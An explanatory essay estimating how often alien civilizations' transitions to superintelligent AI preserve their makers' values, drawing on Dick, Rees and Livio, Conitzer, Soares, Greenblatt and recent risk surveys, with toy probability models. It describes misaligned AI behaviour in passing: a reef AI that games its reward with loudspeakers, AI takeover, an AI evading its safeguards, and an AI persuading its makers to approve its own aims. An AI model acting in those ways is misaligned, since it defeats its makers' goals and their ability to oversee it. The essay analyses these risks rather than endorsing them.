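# How Often Alien Civilizations' Transitions to AI Preserve Their Makers' Values

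## What the question asks and how success is counted

An AI transition is the period in which a species builds artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than itself and that AI comes to steer the species' future. Humanity may be heading into one. If other technological species exist, some may have finished theirs long ago, and the question is in what share of those cases the AI went on to pursue what its makers had valued. Nobody has observed an alien case and humanity's own outcome is still open, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence. The question can also be read in several ways, so an answer has to specify which reading it addresses.

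The makers are the species, or part of a species, that builds the AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds its makers in nearly every kind of thinking. A transition is value-preserving if what the makers valued, or would value on reflection, guides what happens afterwards. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not want it to have. The base rate is the share of AI transitions, across all species, that are value-preserving.

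### Why old civilizations might be machines

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argued that most intelligence in the universe is probably "postbiological", meaning no longer flesh and blood. He started from three premises. First, the oldest civilizations could be billions of years old, since Sun-like stars formed early enough for intelligence to appear in our galaxy four or five billion years ago. Second, a technological civilization lasts at least a century and probably much longer. Third, over long periods culture changes a species faster than biology does. Dick stated a more specific form of this last premise, which he called the Intelligence Principle: "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." A society that declines to improve its intelligence risks losing out to competitors that do.

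From there he reasoned that a civilization more than a thousand years into its computer age has almost certainly switched to machine intelligence. If the biological phase lasts roughly a thousand years and the civilization lasts a billion, only one civilization in a million is still biological.

That figure is a ratio of two durations, and the longer one is a guess. If machine successors typically lasted ten thousand years instead of a billion, about one civilization in eleven would still be biological. Dick acknowledged that social scientists have no accepted theory of cultural evolution, and that even a good one could not predict our own future, let alone another civilization's.

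The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio give a shorter version in *Scientific American*'s "Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It." Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains but not of electronic computers. Machines may overtake humans within a century or two and then persist for billions of years, so an alien civilization that we detected would be unlikely to still be in its brief organic phase.

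"Postbiological" is slightly broader than "AI". The philosopher Susan Schneider also applies it to a biological mind that reaches superintelligence by enhancing itself (*It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien*, Nautilus, 2020). A species that did this would be postbiological without having gone through an AI transition in the sense used here.

More important, Dick's argument does not cover what the machines are for. He quotes MacGowan and Ordway, who wrote in 1966 that any society building highly intelligent automata must resign itself to being "completely dominated and controlled" by them. He also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to usurp humanity and thought we could take pride in them as our descendants. Dick himself left open how postbiological minds would use their powers. A reader could accept his one-in-a-million figure and still put the base rate of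 value preservation anywhere between zero and one.

### The alignment problem on an imagined reef

Suppose a species living on tidal reefs cares most that each brood learns the previous brood's songs and adds one of its own. It builds an AI to look after the nurseries. Nobody can write down what makes a song well learned, so the engineers reward the AI whenever a recording from a nursery sounds right. The AI becomes a superintelligence and ends up running the reefs.

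If the training gave the AI its makers' concern, young reef-dwellers will still be singing a million years later. If it instead gave the AI a concern for recordings that sound right, the AI will cover the seabed with loudspeakers, because they serve that goal better than children do. The engineers cannot easily tell which of the two they have built while the AI is weak, because real nurseries are then the easiest source of good recordings.

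The alignment problem is the problem of building AI that pursues what its makers want. The reef engineers could have gone wrong in stating the goal, in getting the stated goal into the machine, or in checking that it got there. Humans have not finished any of these jobs either. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists three matters for research: defining a system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified.

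Schneider argues that contact with an alien AI could be more dangerous than contact with biological aliens, because a superintelligence could rewrite its own programming and find ways around its safeguards.

An AI can misbehave without having a lasting objective that conflicts with its makers' values. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a spectrum of misbehavior. Some models exploit loopholes or conceal information in pursuit of a goal. At the far end would be a model with a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control, which studies have not demonstrated in deployed models. The lasting objective is what matters for the base rate, because it determines what future the AI brings about.

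### Four quantities and a chain

Astronomers estimate the number of technological civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies a string of factors: the rate at which suitable stars form, the fraction with planets, the fraction of suitable planets where life appears, and so on. The same method works from the point where a species becomes technological. Let

- T = the species develops a technological civilization
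- S = it survives long enough to be able to build superintelligence
- B = it builds superintelligence, which comes to steer its future
- V = that transition preserves the makers' values

Each step presupposes the ones before it, so

P(V | T) = P(S | T) × P(B | S) × P(V | B)

The last factor is the base rate, q. The left-hand side is the rate among all technological species, which is lower than q whenever some species never reach a transition to AI.

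A species can drop out at S through war or natural disaster, though natural disaster probably eliminates few. Dick cites work suggesting that an impact bad enough to bring down civilization might come every 300,000 years, which is about a 0.1% risk over three centuries. A species can drop out at B through inability or by choice. MacGowan and Ordway described one such choice, which is to keep the automata well below their makers' intelligence and destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals.

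As an example with invented numbers, suppose that out of 1,000 technological species, 80% survive long enough to build superintelligence and 75% of those survivors build it. That makes 600 AI transitions. If 240 of them preserve the makers' values, the base rate is 240/600, or 40%, and the rate among all technological species is 240/1,000, or 24%.

Humanity's own chance is a different quantity, P(V | B, H), where H is everything known about humanity. Suppose 200 of the 600 species build their AI in a race and succeed 10% of the time, while the other 400 go slowly and succeed 55% of the time. That gives 20 + 220 = 240 successes, as before, so the base rate is still 40%. But a species that knows it is racing should put its own chance at 10%.

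How much humanity's chance of success differs from the success rate among alien civilizations depends on the source of the difficulty. Part of it may be common difficulty, which every species faces because it comes from the technology. The rest comes from species-specific factors, the traits of mind, society and history that make the problem easier for one species than for another. The mediocrity principle, which treats humanity as typical until there is evidence otherwise, would set the two numbers equal as a starting point.

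Finally, civilizations differ in size. An expanding civilization (or the AI that replaced it) spreads to other stars and takes their resources, while another may stay at home. Rees and Livio think machine successors could well stay at home, since natural selection would no longer be pushing them outward. The resource-weighted base rate counts each civilization by the matter and energy it ends up controlling. If value-preserving civilizations control m units on average and misaligned ones control n, it is

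r = q × m / (q × m + (1 − q) × n)

If q is 40%, m is 10 and n is 30, then r is about 18%. If m is 30 and n is 10 instead, r is about 67%. What we can infer about the sizes m and n from the night sky is a separate question.

| Quantity | Counted among | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's own chance | one species, given all that is known about it | 10% if humanity is racing |
| Base rate | species that undergo an AI transition | 40% |
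| Rate among all technological species | every technological species, including those that never build superintelligence | 24% |
| Resource-weighted base rate | AI transitions, weighted by resources controlled | 18% or 67% |

These are easy to mix up. For instance, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares guesses at how many "technologically advanced aliens" destroy themselves with misaligned AI. His denominator is all technological species, so converting his figure into a base rate requires a further guess about how many of them build superintelligence.

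The relevant number is humanity's own chance of success if the question is survival on Earth, and the resource-weighted rate if the question is how most of the universe will end up being used. The resource-weighted rate also bears on acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. This is because the rate indicates whose values a distant partner with much to offer is likely to hold.

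### Success by degrees

So far V has been a yes or a no, but real outcomes would be less clear-cut. The reef AI might care about young singers but freeze the repertoire as it stood at training, so that no brood ever adds a song again. The novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, which the essay *Varieties of Doom* calls quasi-utopian, is a well-known fictional case. In it, a superintelligence follows its instructions to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies" for uploaded humans who now live as ponies.

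In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had managed to align humans with ant interests, and he describes several near misses. He judges the results by what the ants would want in their own concepts, not by what humans think is good for ants. In one version, humans spear anteaters and build bridges but never study disease, and colonies die of a fungal infection nobody understands. In another, humans breed anteaters on farms because killing one near a colony is so satisfying. In a third, they know about the fungus but may take only actions that ants can recognize, so they steer infected ants away and never develop an antifungal. In a fourth, they expand across the galaxy to protect the ants but treat the ant hill as sacred, so the ants never leave Earth.

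Conitzer finds none of his seven versions completely satisfactory, but some are clearly worse than others. The farms leave the ants worse off than if there were no humans. The galactic guard keeps the ants safe more or less forever but provides nothing else they might have liked.

One way to handle this is to score each transition from 0 to 1 by how much the makers got of what they could have had. Suppose 60 of the 240 successes above score 1, the other 180 score one half, and the failures score 0. A strict judge who demands nearly everything reports a base rate of 10%, a lenient judge who accepts one half reports 40%, and the average score is 25%. The judges differ only on what counts as success, so anyone offering a base rate should state the minimum score they count.

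Some futures may have no score, however. In Conitzer's last version, a human council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and ends up accelerating some of them to nearly the speed of light. He doubts that there is an answer to what the ants would want, because ants able to understand the options would no longer be ants as they are. If superintelligence is to its makers as humans are to ants, the same problem applies to what the makers "would value on reflection", and for some futures there would be no fact about whether their values survived. The problem mostly goes away if makers can come to understand their options with patient help, a possibility Conitzer considers but is not confident in.

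This report counts a transition as a success if the AI does what the people who built it wanted, even if others of their species wanted something else. Suppose the people of the northern reefs finish their AI first and it spreads northern songs everywhere. That counts as a success, although the southerners lose everything they cared about. A count of how often a whole species gets what it values would be lower.

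Values can also change. Later generations of reef-dwellers might give up singing for something they like better, and if they came to that freely, an AI that helped them has preserved their values in the sense that matters. Schneider expects that some early superintelligences may keep goals typical of living things, such as survival, and that self-improvement could then quickly make them unrecognizable. Becoming unrecognizable would not by itself show that an AI had failed to preserve its makers' values. It is harder to judge an AI that talks its makers into approving of whatever it was going to do anyway. A reasonable test is whether the makers, before the change, would have accepted the way it came about, although a skilled enough persuader makes even that difficult to apply.

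### Aligned by accident

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, would count some accidental successes as alignment. He describes an alien that cares only about filling the universe with computronium, matter arranged to compute as well as possible. The alien builds an AI that values calculating pi. To do this, the AI fills the universe with computronium, so the alien gets exactly what it wanted. Bensinger would call this AI aligned with the alien by default, or by accident, rather than a misaligned AI that happens to do the right thing.

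That seems right for counting purposes. The alien has no preference about why the computronium is there, so the AI has no goal that its maker objected to. But the match would break if the AI found that a narrower kind of machine calculates pi faster, because it would build that instead, and the future would no longer contain what the alien valued. The case also depends on the alien wanting one simple thing that is useful for many other goals. The reef-dwellers, who want living children, changing songs and a link between generations, could hardly get all that from an AI pursuing something else.

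Some people think success is much easier to achieve. *Senses of Alignment by Default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts views of the problem from least to most optimistic. The most optimistic view is that advanced intelligence necessarily brings aligned behavior. This claim becomes ambiguous when applied across species. If every superintelligence arrives at the same values, then the reef AI and the pi AI will share values, and at least one of them will no longer share its makers' values, unless those makers would also adopt the new values on reflection.

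### Preserved is not the same as good

A transition can preserve its makers' values and still be bad by human standards. If the reef-dwellers have always drowned the young who cannot learn to sing, and would still approve however long they reflected, then an AI that continues the practice without error on a million worlds has preserved their values completely. Makers who never cared about conscious experience might be content with successors that have none. Rees and Livio say such a future would look rather bleak to us. Conversely, the AI with the loudspeakers drowns nobody but still counts as a failure, because it does not preserve the reef-dwellers' values.

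## Numbers people have offered

Very few people have given a number for how often AI transitions go wrong for other species. The clearest figure comes from Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In 2022 he said he would "wildly guess" that one third of technologically advanced aliens accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

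Soares admitted he did not have much of an argument. He had a general sense that the alignment problem is "hard but not that hard". He also guessed that a fair number of species are smarter, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated than humans by the time they reach our level of technology. A hive mind, for instance, might not need to rush. He added that every species has a strong interest in handling the problem well. This last reason is weak, since humans have the same interest and he does not expect it to save them.

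As noted earlier, this is a share of technologically advanced species, not of AI transitions. If a share d of those species never reaches a transition, the base rate is

q = 1 − (1/3) / (1 − d)

| Species that never reach an AI transition | Failures among the rest | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 67% |
| one in nine | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| one in four | 44% | 56% |
| three in five | 83% | 17% |

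The bottom row matters because one reader of Soares's essay thought that most species would be destroyed in their own version of the Cuban missile crisis, or sterilized by a virus, before they reached AI. If that reader is right and the one third still refers to all technological species, Soares's hopeful-sounding number implies that most AI transitions fail. He probably meant only species that had already survived such dangers, which would put his base rate at about two thirds, but "technologically advanced" could describe either group.

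### Checking one guess against another

In the same essay, Soares imagined a humanity that never builds superintelligence. He gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that we keep control of our part of the universe. If we are overpowered, then, his estimates imply a 37.5% chance (30/80) that misaligned AI is responsible.

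The 37.5% figure is close to one third, but the one third is a share of species, while the 37.5% is a share of whoever gets to Earth and wins. A species that dies in a nuclear war belongs only to the first group, and a civilization that spreads fast has a better chance of being in the second.

Either difference could account for the gap. If one species in nine never reaches a transition, one third of all species is 37.5% of those that do, which matches the table. Or every species might reach one, and each misaligned AI might be 1.2 times as likely as each value-preserving civilization to be the one that arrives here. Both adjustments are small, so the guesses are compatible. Their agreement does little to confirm them, though, because Soares made both for one essay, presumably from the same hunch. He expected to find some of his numbers inconsistent if he thought about them longer.

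Another reader disputed the 80%, arguing that contact might be hundreds of millions of years away, and that by then even humans without AI could have reached the limits of technology and be able to defend themselves. If so, the 20% should be higher. The ratio of 50 to 30 could stay the same, and only that ratio matters for the base rate.

### Doomed humans and competent aliens

Soares added in a footnote that he was inclined to go lower than one third, "but for the one evolved species we've seen seeming dead-set on destroying itself." Humanity's example thus made him somewhat more pessimistic about aliens, but he is far more pessimistic about humanity itself. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) complains that Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, tell people that AI will kill their children with a probability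 above 90%. Soares was no less pessimistic in 2025, when he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* summarizes the book as arguing that superintelligence built in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction.

These views are compatible. The book's warning is about AI built with anything like current techniques and understanding, so it would not apply to a species that waited until it understood more. In a 2024 online discussion, Soares said that much of his expectation of human failure lies in worlds where "dath ilan", Yudkowsky's fictional, much better coordinated version of Earth, could cope with the alignment problem but the real Earth comes nowhere near.

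Still, Soares's combination of views requires humanity to be well below average, in roughly the bottom third of species. If species placed as badly as ours succeed 10% of the time, and two thirds of all species succeed, then species like ours can make up at most 37% of the total. Any more would bring the average below two thirds, even if every other species succeeded.

Soares may be right about that, but he has only one species to look at. The reader who had disputed the 80% also asked why Soares expected so many aliens to be smarter or better coordinated, and said that knowing he had this intuition was no reason to adopt it. The person who replied did not know Soares's reasoning either, and suggested only that the hive mind was an example and not central to it.

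The reader who brought up the missile crisis started from Soares's pessimism about humanity but reached the opposite conclusion about aliens. If AI will very probably ruin humanity, the reader argued, we should expect it to ruin most other species that get that far. We would then be more likely to meet a paperclip maximizer (the stock example of a misaligned AI, which turns everything into paperclips) built by ant-people than the ant-people themselves. That implies a failure rate above one half, compared with Soares's one third. The argument treats humanity as typical, which Soares refuses to do.

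### Other figures, and people who gave none

In the 2024 discussion of whether civilizations could insure one another against AI takeover, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover on Earth at about 35%. He guessed that even in the worst tenth of possibilities, where alignment turns out to be especially hard, about 30% of civilizations in a position like ours would avoid a takeover. He said he had not thought about this very carefully. His figures are for civilizations that look about as competent as humanity, so they are not a base rate for all species. A civilization could also avoid a takeover and still not get a future it would value.

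Some numbers are easy to mistake for estimates of the base rate. A series of forum posts from 2025 on spacefaring civilizations gives a "speculative guess" of 90% for the hypothesis that a civilization descended from humanity would produce about as much value as others would. That could be true whether civilizations usually preserve their makers' values or usually fail to, so the 90% is compatible with nearly any base rate. The astronomer Michael Garrett's pessimistic estimate is of how long civilizations last, not whether their values survive them. One participant in the insurance discussion assumed, for a worked example, that evolved life aligns its AI half the time, so it would be a mistake to cite that figure as anyone's opinion.

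Soares's essay came with a form where readers could register probabilities. The question about aliens was how good the future would be if a random species took over *after* solving its alignment problem, so the answers can't be used to estimate how often species solve it. One reader started to fill in the form but gave up, unsure whose idea of value to apply. Anyone asked for a base rate could reasonably give up for a similar reason, because the answer depends on how much of what the makers wanted has to survive for their values to count as preserved.

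Others have left the number out because they did not need it. A writer on how natural selection and culture might shape alien values says only that "some fraction" of spacefaring civilizations is presumably misaligned AI. The writer's argument was that such AIs would weaken evolution's influence on the values found in space, and any sizeable fraction would do that. A commenter in a related debate gave a practical reason for concentrating on humanity, which is that people alive today can change humanity's future but not what happens to aliens.

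### One number can hide two opinions

Even a carefully considered "one third" would be ambiguous. Matolcsi quotes a related point that Soares made about humanity, based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into equally real branches. Soares said that believing humanity has a 20% chance of success doesn't mean believing that 20% of the branches starting from today succeed. He guessed that the outcome is already "grossly overdetermined", so that nearly all the branches end the same way and the 20% only expresses our ignorance of which way that is. If success now depended on 75 coin flips all landing well, about one branch in 40 billion trillion would succeed.

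Matolcsi does not believe the odds are that long. He also thinks the relevant group includes not just the branches that split off from today onwards but also civilizations roughly similar to ours, such as versions of humanity that branched off 200 years ago. A wider group is less likely to share one fate, because its members can differ more in competence.

The same ambiguity affects estimates about aliens. The blog post *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates it with a story in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The expected number is five billion, although the only possible numbers are zero and ten billion.

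Suppose Ann and Bo both say that one third of AI transitions fail. Ann thinks each species runs a separate one-in-three risk. Bo thinks alignment is either easy for every species or practically impossible for every species, and gives the second possibility a one-in-three chance. Ann would put the chance that ten species all fail at one in 59,000, while Bo would put it at one in three. If they found the ruins of a single species that had failed, Ann would keep her estimate at one third, but Bo would conclude that nearly every species fails.

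Soares seems to be somewhere between Ann and Bo. He let humanity's example change his guess about aliens, which Ann would not do, but he also believes in competent civilizations that succeed where Earth fails, which Bo's view rules out. In the insurance discussion he gave a "decent chance" that failures among civilizations resembling ours are extremely correlated, so within that group he is closer to Bo. He never said how wide a range of base rates he considers possible. Greenblatt's guess about the worst tenth of cases comes closest to such a range, which makes it more informative than another single percentage would have been, although he spent little time on it.

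### What the guesses are worth

Soares described his numbers as rough, unstable and off the cuff, and said he might revise them if he spent more minutes on them. He published them because they are more informative than words like "unlikely", which is a good reason. The one third is therefore a fairly clear report of what Soares thought in 2022, but that doesn't make it good evidence about aliens.

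Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI transitions. Weather forecasters build one by finding out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts of a 30% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of those days, and the forecaster can adjust. Skill at forecasting elections or the progress of AI might carry over a little, but the hard part here is guessing what other technological species are like, which ordinary forecasts don't test.

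The guesses are also not independent. Soares, Greenblatt and Matolcsi belong to one circle, read one another's arguments and use the same vocabulary. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, write that the AI safety community has a central figure, Yudkowsky, but no central unifying argument, and that his book with Soares lacks the evidence its title implies. They are not neutral, since they have a commercial interest in building AI and the people they criticize have accused them of work that will destroy the world. But the worry about a shared source doesn't depend on trusting them, because if five people took their sense of how hard alignment is from the same writer, their agreement would count for little more than one opinion.

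The estimates show little agreement. One person says that a third fail, a reader of the same essay argues for more than half, and Greenblatt's numbers are for a narrower group. One of the people gloomiest about humanity expects most aliens to succeed, which is perhaps the most useful point here. A person can think alignment is beyond us and still give a high base rate if they also think we are unusually bad at it. Someone who started with no idea whether the base rate was nearer 10% or 90% would have little reason to become much more certain after reading these guesses.

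## Reasoning from humanity's chances to other species' chances

Far more people have estimated humanity's chance of losing control of AI than have guessed at the chance for aliens, and some of the surveys are only months old. These estimates apply to other species only to the extent that they rest on difficulties that any species would face. If a forecaster expects trouble mainly because human companies and countries are racing each other, the forecast is little evidence about other species.

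### What people expect for humanity

The most widely used question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

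Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, so they shouldn't count as 241 separate opinions. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. However, the typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Simple averaging would not explain that rise.

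Estimates vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question before the event began. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection among attendees.

Other recent surveys cover different events. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, mostly current or former government employees. The team recruited through professional networks, so the sample may lean toward people who already take AI seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus, a public forecasting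 site, had a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauk, citing the 2023 survey | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| Kauk | 241 language models, November 2026 | The same | Median 10% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same | Mean 50.5% |
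| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US national security practitioners, April to July 2026 | AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%, middle half 15% to 75% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May to June 2026 | By 2100, an AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Metaculus users, March 2026 | AI's share of the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |

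The practitioners' estimates depended heavily on the event in question. Their median estimate for AI operating outside human control was 33%, but a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them evidently think people could lose control of AI and survive.

Answers also depend on how the question is asked. When researchers in another survey described their concerns in their own words, only 3% said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is consistent with the 5% median, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something likelier. Some people close to the technology are more pessimistic. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that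 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together 169 people, including experts in particular risks and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts. The two groups' estimates of existential risk differed by roughly a factor of ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they did equally well overall on 38 near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. Their short-term record therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term estimate.

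None of these surveys asked for P(V | B, H), the chance that humanity's transition to AI preserves its values, given that a transition happens. Most of the estimates include futures in which nobody ever builds superintelligence. If a respondent thinks catastrophe is 10% likely and a transition 50% likely, and sees no danger without a transition, the implied risk of catastrophe given a transition is 20%. The experts' 10% estimate for rapid progress is closer to being conditional on a transition, since AI matches or surpasses the best humans in that scenario. But it covers only deaths, so it leaves out an AI that takes over without killing many people and then ignores what they valued. It may also include deaths from weapons that humans used AI to make.

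The word "disempowerment" causes a problem in the opposite direction. A successful transition, as defined here, also ends with AI steering the future, and some respondents might call that disempowerment even if the AI did exactly what humanity wanted.

### Which reasons carry over

Some of the difficulty comes with the technology. Every species that goes through an AI transition must at some point judge work it could not have done itself. Any species that trains its AI on rewards also has the reef engineers' problem of finding out which goal the AI has learned. A forecast for humanity that rests on these parts of the common difficulty also applies to other species.

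Other reasons are specific to humans. The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues complained that officials lack technical expertise, that government cannot test AI systems independently, and that no process exists for making decisions in response to warning signs. A species with better institutions might have none of these problems. Some reasons are only partly specific to humans. Human values are hard to put into a machine partly because they are complicated, and Bensinger's alien that wanted only computronium would have found this easier.

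Kauk asked each language model to name the most likely primary cause of a catastrophe, and 88% of answers named "rogue AI," which the prompt defined as the inherent difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. Only 10% named competitive pressure, and almost none named organizational failures or malicious use. If the models are repeating what people have written, most of that writing seems to blame the technology.

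But having to name one cause hides how causes combine. Suppose that making an AI safe takes ten years of careful work and that a rivalry leaves humanity only three. Both the difficulty of the problem and the hurry cause the rogue AI that results. A species that could take its time would succeed with the same technology. So an estimate for humanity can rest mainly on fear of rogue AI and still apply poorly to other species.

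The Forecasting Research Institute found that both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. But the experts' 2% and 10% are poor estimates of the risks for a species that develops AI slowly and one that develops it quickly. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, which is closer to no transition, at least for a while, than to a slow transition.

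The widest disagreements about humanity's chances are probably about the technology itself, and these transfer best to other species. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at effectively zero. If Yampolskiy is right because nobody can control a superintelligence, the base rate of civilizations whose values survive the transition is close to zero, but if LeCun is right because AI is a tool like any other, it may be close to one. Field also found that many experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, so some of the disagreement may just reflect differences in what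 they have read.

### Ants and the gap in understanding

Conitzer's story of humans aligned with ants suggests another possible common difficulty. The makers of a superintelligence may be unable to direct it sensibly because they cannot conceive of its best options. He also imagines humans who are allowed only to give the ants information. They tell the ants where the food and the predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the colonies. He thinks Scientist AI, a proposed kind of AI that would answer questions but not act, could leave us in a similar position.

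There is a decent argument for extending Conitzer's point about humans to aliens, whom he does not discuss. A species can build AI as soon as it is clever enough, and it may well do so soon afterwards. Makers would then tend to be near the minimum intelligence needed to build AI. If the range above that minimum is enormous, even a hive mind twice as clever as humanity would still be near the bottom of it.

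The obvious reply is that there may not be much further to go. Conitzer considers two versions of it. The first is that human intelligence is already near some kind of peak, which he finds implausible because humans appeared so recently. The second is that language and culture, perhaps with AI's help, could bring every important option within reach. He counters that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after it was first developed.

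The quantum example seems weaker than he suggests. Engineers design lasers and computer chips without an intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics, and a maker directing an AI may likewise need only to compare the results of its options, without understanding how each one works. For the base rate, though, it hardly matters who is right, because any species that builds computers must have some way of accumulating knowledge across generations, which ants have only in the most limited sense. Whether or not culture closes the gap for humans, the same is probably true for most makers.

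Species could still differ in whether they enhance their own minds. Conitzer assumes that brains stay roughly as they are, with no cyborgs and no biological enhancement. That simplification is convenient for a chapter about humans, but other species might not fit it. Makers who had already redesigned their own minds, or who grew more intelligent alongside their AI, would face a smaller gap between themselves and their AI.

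They could also differ in how much they lose from the gap. In the earlier example, humans guard the ants across the galaxy but leave the ant hill as it is. Makers who want their reef to stay the same forever would lose almost nothing under such a guardian, but makers who long to explore would lose most of what they could have had. Conitzer allows that we might settle for something like this, as long as we admit what we are giving up.

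The analogy cannot provide a failure rate. Ants did not build humans, whereas makers can shape their AI while it is still weak, and Conitzer sets aside whether any of his kinds of alignment could be achieved. He does give a reason to think that even successful makers will fall short of a full score. If no species can score above one half, a strict judge will report that the base rate of success is zero, while a lenient judge who accepts one half can still count successes.

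He also suggests that aligning superintelligence really well may require solving nearly every problem in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts. These problems would presumably be the same for every species. But he notes that computer scientists look for good-enough solutions to problems they can't solve efficiently, and that a long period of reflection might help here. If so, species with more time to reflect would have an advantage.

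### Treating humanity as typical

Under the mediocrity principle, humanity's chance serves as the estimate for every species. This is more reasonable than it may sound. Humans are racing to build AI, but that makes them unusual only if most other species don't race, and nobody has observed whether they do.

Still, the principle does not require assuming that other species share every human trait to the same degree. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and lowers humanity's chances to 30% because its governments are quarrelsome. Some other species will have quarrelsome governments, or an equivalent, and some will not. If humanity's rivalries are a little worse than usual, the estimate for a random species should be somewhere above 30%. How far above depends on how unusual those rivalries are, which forecasters cannot learn by studying humans alone.

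A bigger limitation is that humanity's result isn't in yet. Even a finished human transition would be only one case. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for learning from few observations, shows how little one case is worth. If every base rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely to begin with, then after s successes in n transitions the estimate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that a transition preserves its makers' values at 1/2 with no observations, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. We have not yet observed a completed transition, only a species approaching one. We can therefore use the mediocrity principle only to apply a forecast of humanity's transition to other species, not an observed outcome.

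A single case also can't show how much cases vary. If a diver measures one adult reef animal at 40 centimeters, 40 is a fair guess for the average, but the diver doesn't know whether adults range from 38 to 42 or from 5 to 500. How much weight humanity's example deserves depends on how much species differ in their ability to preserve their values through a transition to AI.

Lastly, humanity may be typical when every species counts equally but atypical when species are weighted by the resources they control. For example, half of all species might be as hasty as humans while a few cautious early ones control most of the resources. Humanity's chances would then be a poor guide to the resource-weighted base rate.

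### A model with three levels of difficulty

A small model with invented numbers makes these dependencies easier to see. Suppose the alignment problem is easy, middling or hard, and that its difficulty is the same for every species.

| | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the problem is this difficult | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Share of species in general that succeed | 95% | 50% | 2% |
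| Humanity's chance of success | 95% | 20% | 2% |

Humanity differs from the rest only in the middling case. If the problem is easy almost any species manages, and if it is hard almost none does, so competence and coordination matter mainly in between. The expected base rate is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.446

or about 45%. Humanity's own chance is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.296

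or about 30%. A forecaster who gave humanity 30% and assumed that this applied to everyone would be too pessimistic about aliens by 15 points.

Suppose humanity fails. The prior probability that the problem is easy and humanity fails is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The corresponding figure is 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 for a middling problem and 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294 for a hard one, which brings the total to 0.704. Dividing each figure by the total gives new probabilities of 1% for easy, 57% for middling and 42% for hard, which lower the base rate to about 31%. If humanity succeeds instead, the same calculation gives 64%, 34% and 2%, which raise the base rate to about 78%.

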